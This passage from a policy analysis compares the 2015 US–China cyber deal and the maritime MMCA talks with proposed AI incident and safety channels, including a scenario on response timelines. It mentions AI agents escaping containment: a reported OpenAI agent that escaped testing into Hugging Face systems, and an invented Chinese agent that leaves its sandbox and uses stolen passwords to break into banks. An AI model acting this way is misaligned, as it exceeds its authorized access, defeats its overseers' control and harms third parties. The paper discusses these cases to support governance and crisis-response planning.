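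The difference matters most for the understanding reached in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, he described a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that selects and fires on a single truck on its own would break the first version but arguably not the second. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), a Voice of America report, said that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That principle is too general to show whether China accepted either of Bessent's versions.

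Bessent was a strange messenger for a promise about weapons, since neither the Treasury nor his counterpart, He Lifeng, has any forces. Trump and Xi command forces and could give the orders themselves, but the PLA would need a rule from the CMC precise enough to apply to a particular drone or missile system. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

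## Which lessons from the cyber and maritime agreements apply to AI

### Plans for the AI talks

By the time the AI talks opened in New York, specialists had published several plans for running them. Godek and Elmgren borrowed the most from the maritime agreement. In September 2026 they proposed a standing U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, in which officials would define and classify AI risks and incidents so that both sides used the terms in the same way. The officials would also routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, and agree on how to notify each other of new incidents. After an incident, they would consult each other and review what had happened.

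Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group with specialist subgroups, a format adapted from the MMCA, and the two governments would build it in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, in both military and civilian fields. The MMCA never needed industry because navies run their own ships. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, presumably including armed drones, to existing defense channels such as the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link.

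The review after an incident may be the most useful part. The MMCA's special meeting on the 2001 collision took five months to arrange. An AI agreement could set a deadline for the review before an incident raises tensions.

Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department run a notification channel, supported by CAISI, with the MFA and the CAC as its Chinese counterparts. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose deputy director is a military officer. An AI version could take its deputy from CAISI. The CAC could also lead on the Chinese side, which would connect the channel more directly to technical experts.

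Sheehan covers the whole range of subjects the two governments might discuss and suggests a Chinese body for each.

| Subject | Chinese body | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing of advanced models | CAC and the bodies under it | Little practice in dealing with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Its coordinating role is informal |
| The scientific future of AI | Ministry of Science and Technology | Mostly indirect influence on domestic rules |
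| Practical applications and industry standards | MIIT | Supports AI rules that the CAC leads |
| International governance | MFA and the party's foreign affairs commission | The MFA cannot direct the other agencies |

The CAC suits safety talks better now than it would have a few years ago. It used to test models mainly for politically unwelcome content. Sheehan writes that over roughly the past two years it has also taken up AI-enabled hacking and the risks of AI agents. In 2025, two bodies under it published a framework that covers loss of human control. Sheehan suggests that the CAC lead a working group and someone else head the delegation.

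Kimmel polled 13 people on which subjects were worth starting with. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in *Track II* dialogues, unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

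Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

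Kimmel found only thirteen people, through professional contacts and referrals, so their ratings can't support a precise ranking. The gap between the groups is more informative. Those who had negotiated with Beijing expected less, though they may have been judging AI by the failures they remembered. The seven officials were all American, so their ratings are only a guess at what Beijing would accept.

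MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the modest exchange of testing methods described earlier, without bargaining. They would start with hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure, because engineers can treat these as technical problems. Agreed limits on AI might follow once the two sides regained some trust. They think others expect too much too soon. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as model theft.

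Even MacCarthy and Schonander's plan needs a counterpart with some authority. They suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings when something urgent happens, and the person contacted would need permission to answer.

### An envoy with a mandate from Xi

The 2015 negotiations moved quickly once Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, but Xi had probably decided to make a deal before Meng left. Asking for another envoy of Meng's standing may therefore not be enough to secure an agreement on AI. The Americans already face a Politburo member, He Lifeng, in the AI talks, and so far they have not obtained a promise comparable to the 2015 one.

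An envoy's instructions matter more than his rank. The Americans took Wang Lei's remarks about Volt Typhoon seriously even though he controlled no hackers. Asking Beijing what an envoy is authorized to settle would be more useful than asking for someone more senior.

Beijing may not have decided what it wants its envoy to settle. Xiao wrote in early September that China had not yet publicly stated a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. China may have had private objectives. In 2015 both governments published the promise on theft in nearly the same words. Matching public statements like these are a fair test of whether an envoy has obtained a commitment, and the Shenzhen understanding does not meet that test.

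### A seat for the body that controls the conduct

The record of the 2015 promise gives surprisingly little support to the idea that talks should include whoever can order the disputed conduct to stop. The MSS kept stealing even though it had a seat, while the PLA cut back without one. A seat ensures that an agency hears the complaint, but whether it acts depends on its orders and on what it gains from the conduct.

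The idea works better for dangers that both governments want to avoid, because the controlling agency then has its own reason to act. The best example is probably AI help with weapons of mass destruction. According to the Asia Society analysis, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The analysis suggests that this field may be the most workable early agenda for technical exchange, and cites China's own AI safety framework, which lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse.

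Yet Sheehan's matching of counterparts does not cover weapons of mass destruction. If China's experts on these weapons work in its weapons laboratories, both governments may hesitate to let them meet their American counterparts.

The same problem is more serious for hacking. The Asia Society analysis expects the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, to insist on a major role in assessing advanced models. In China, the MSS helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities. Both agencies know a great deal about AI-enabled hacking, but they also spy on each other's countries, and each would treat a technical exchange partly as a chance to collect intelligence. The Asia Society analysis does not consider the NSA a logical participant in the early stages. Civilian officials could attend instead, if they can get answers from their own intelligence agencies. In China,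 that may require more senior leaders to intervene, because the CAC and the MSS answer to different party commissions.

### A narrow scope and a fixed calendar

After Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that "AI" could mean anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. It said that unless officials picked a few concrete problems, they risked creating another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances." Its suggested early wins included a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi reached a very similar understanding a year later.

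That success also shows the limits of a narrow scope, since neither government seems to have given anything up. Naval officers have likewise discussed signals and distances under the MMCA for decades, with little public evidence that the talks made flying safer. AI officials could similarly spend years discussing definitions and count each meeting as progress.

A regular calendar does not guarantee contact in an emergency either. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing have negotiated several agreements on crisis communications, but Beijing rarely uses the links in a crisis. The Cold War hotline, which advocates of hotlines often cite, solved a problem of speed between two governments that wanted to communicate. Before the 1963 hotline agreement, according to an article in Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner and hoped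 he would not stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It would have helped little if Moscow had preferred silence, as Beijing often has.

Regular meetings are still worth having, because officials learn whom to call and a missed session gives early warning of trouble. The AI dialogue does not yet have regular meetings.

The agenda also has to be easier to change than the meeting schedule. Ships avoid one another in much the same way as they did in 1998, but an AI agenda written for the 2024 Geneva talks might have missed the kind of incident Xiao describes from 2026. In that incident, an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and responders contained it with help from an open-source Chinese model.

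### Keeping the channel apart from other disputes

American specialists who disagree about much else want export controls kept out of the AI safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. McGuire favors tighter export controls, but he doesn't think they rule out cooperation on safety. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in May 2026 that Washington should again reject any trade of chips for safety, as it did in 2024.

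This separation suits the United States, because chip controls are, as Stanciuc reports, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Xiao would like both governments to show a different kind of restraint by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and notes that Bessent, who leads the American side, had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

The 2015 deal is the best argument against keeping issues separate. Washington got Xi's promise by linking hacking to sanctions and to the success of his state visit. American officials probably would not have got it by October if they had kept the subject in a quiet technical channel. Linking issues can help extract a promise that the other side does not want to make. But an incident channel depends mostly on staying open afterward, and separating issues helps with that. Elmgren and Koh argue that China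 is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if it sees the danger for itself, and they find some signs that it does. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The separation held for at least one week in November 2026, when Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI despite the new chip restrictions. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect it, AsiaOne reported.

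The trade truce may be a harder test. The leaders extended it by two months in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and its future may depend on their planned meeting in Miami in mid-December. Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. If the truce collapses, keeping tariffs off the AI agenda will not help much, because the same two men will be fighting over tariffs elsewhere. Civilian regulators would be less exposed to that dispute, but it could still affect them.

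### A hypothetical break-in

The following case is invented. On a Friday in December, a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds stolen passwords online and uses them to enter the networks of three American banks. By 2 p.m. in Washington, investigators have traced the traffic to rented servers in southwestern China. In Beijing it is 3 a.m. on Saturday. The Americans can't tell whether they are dealing with Chinese intelligence, criminals or an accident, and the company's night staff have noticed nothing.

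The company's engineers are best able to stop the agent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, says the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams primarily lead the response to an incident. The speed of a government channel is therefore limited by how quickly it can reach those teams.

**A police hotline on the 2015 model.** The FBI calls the MPS and sends a request in the form the two sides agreed on in 2015. The police could quickly confirm the basic facts, find out who rents the servers, send officers to the company and, in practice, make it switch the agent off. But the duty officer may hesitate to treat an accident as a crime, and if the company also works for the MSS, he will want permission before acting against it. In the Boyusec case, the Americans waited weeks and got no useful answer.

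**A military review on the MMCA model.** The Pentagon can request a call on the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh note that this requires 48 hours' notice, so the two sides could not count on speaking before Sunday afternoon, Washington time. A PLA officer could then say that no military unit was involved, which would help if the Americans believed him, but he could not give orders to a private company. The review might wait until a working group met in the spring, unless Beijing agreed to a special meeting. By then the agent would be long gone, but the two sides could still compare records and work out why nobody had noticed it sooner.

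The military channel would suit a mistake by the armed forces much better. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report of one such mistake. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were in the air when a closer review exposed the error. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have needed to reach an American commander rather than the Treasury or an AI regulator.

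In the **Treasury–vice premier channel**, Bessent's staff would call He Lifeng's. The Treasury would soon know a lot about the damage, since the victims are banks, but neither office could analyze the agent. He Lifeng's staff would have to ask the CAC, its cybersecurity body CNCERT or the company. The vice premier does not command the CAC, but few Chinese executives would ignore a call from his office. His answer might take a day, but it would carry more weight than a police officer's, which would matter most if Washington had begun to consider retaliation.

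| Channel | Who can confirm the facts | Who can order the developer to act | When a reply might come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police hotline | MPS investigators | The MPS, unless another agency protects the company | Within hours if the duty officer has permission; otherwise perhaps weeks |
| Military review | The PLA, about its own units | Nobody in the channel | About two days for a call, months for a review |
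| Treasury–vice premier | Other agencies, when He Lifeng asks them | The CAC; He Lifeng has influence | Perhaps a day |

A duty desk at the CAC or CNCERT would be a better first call than any of these. With the developer's after-hours phone number and standing permission to confirm a few facts, it could do more in the first hour. Xiao similarly proposes beginning with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. The police could step in if the company refused to cooperate, and He Lifeng could vouch for the answer if the Americans doubted it.

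Elmgren and Koh suggest keeping attribution and clearly hostile acts by states out of the channel. Even a well-staffed desk would have trouble applying these rules, because on that Friday afternoon the Americans don't yet know whether the act is hostile, and they would be calling partly to find out. The two governments could agree to treat an incident as technical until one of them had good evidence that it wasn't.

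The desk officer would also know that confirming the company's role might give Washington grounds for sanctions. Both sides could promise not to use alerts as evidence, but American officials could not easily make that promise for Congress or the banks' lawyers.

If the agent were American and the banks Chinese, Beijing would probably call the State Department or CAISI. CAISI works with the leading developers and would know whom to contact in an emergency. A large company would almost certainly stop its agent in its own interest, but CAISI could not order it to. If the developer were small and had no arrangement with the government, CAISI might first have to find out how to reach it.

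### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The 2015 promise covered what a government did or knowingly supported. In the invented case, the Chinese government did neither, so it would not have broken a promise worded that way. To cover such accidents, each government would have to promise to supervise its companies adequately, which is even harder to judge than intent. That promise would also be awkward for Washington because its arrangements with AI companies are mostly voluntary.

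Accidents are easier for a government to admit than theft, because admitting one doesn't mean confessing to a policy. But pressure works less well on them. Sanctions could push Xi to restrain hackers who took orders, whereas a threat cannot deter a malfunction and can only encourage more careful testing. A Navy crew also knows which country's fighter has cut in front of it, but an AI accident can look like an attack, and Xiao fears that a government with too little time to tell them apart would retaliate.

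Compliance would be much harder to observe as well. Both crews see an intercept, and cameras often record it. If China promised to test every advanced model for hacking ability before release, Americans could not watch the tests. They could download China's open-source models and test them, which would show what a model can do but not what its developer checked. Chinese officials could not do the same with closed American models, so this checking would favor Washington. Americans may not always publish what they find. According to the Asia Society analysis, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluation reports.

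Lastly, the maritime talks have had clear owners, an American command in the Pacific and the Chinese navy, for most of three decades. AI talks have no clear owner in either capital, and CAISI has no obvious technical counterpart in China. Sheehan recounts that in 2024 foreign experts told China it would need its own safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. After agencies competed to run it, Beijing launched an association of existing organizations in 2025. Sheehan has heard that the association comes under the NDRC, but it is formally outside the government, and he can't tell whether it has any power that its members lacked before. An American who wanted to compare test results with a Chinese official would still have to choose among that association, the CAC's standards body and the institutes under MIIT. The coordinating group that Godek and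 Elmgren propose would be useful even if it only worked out which of them to contact.
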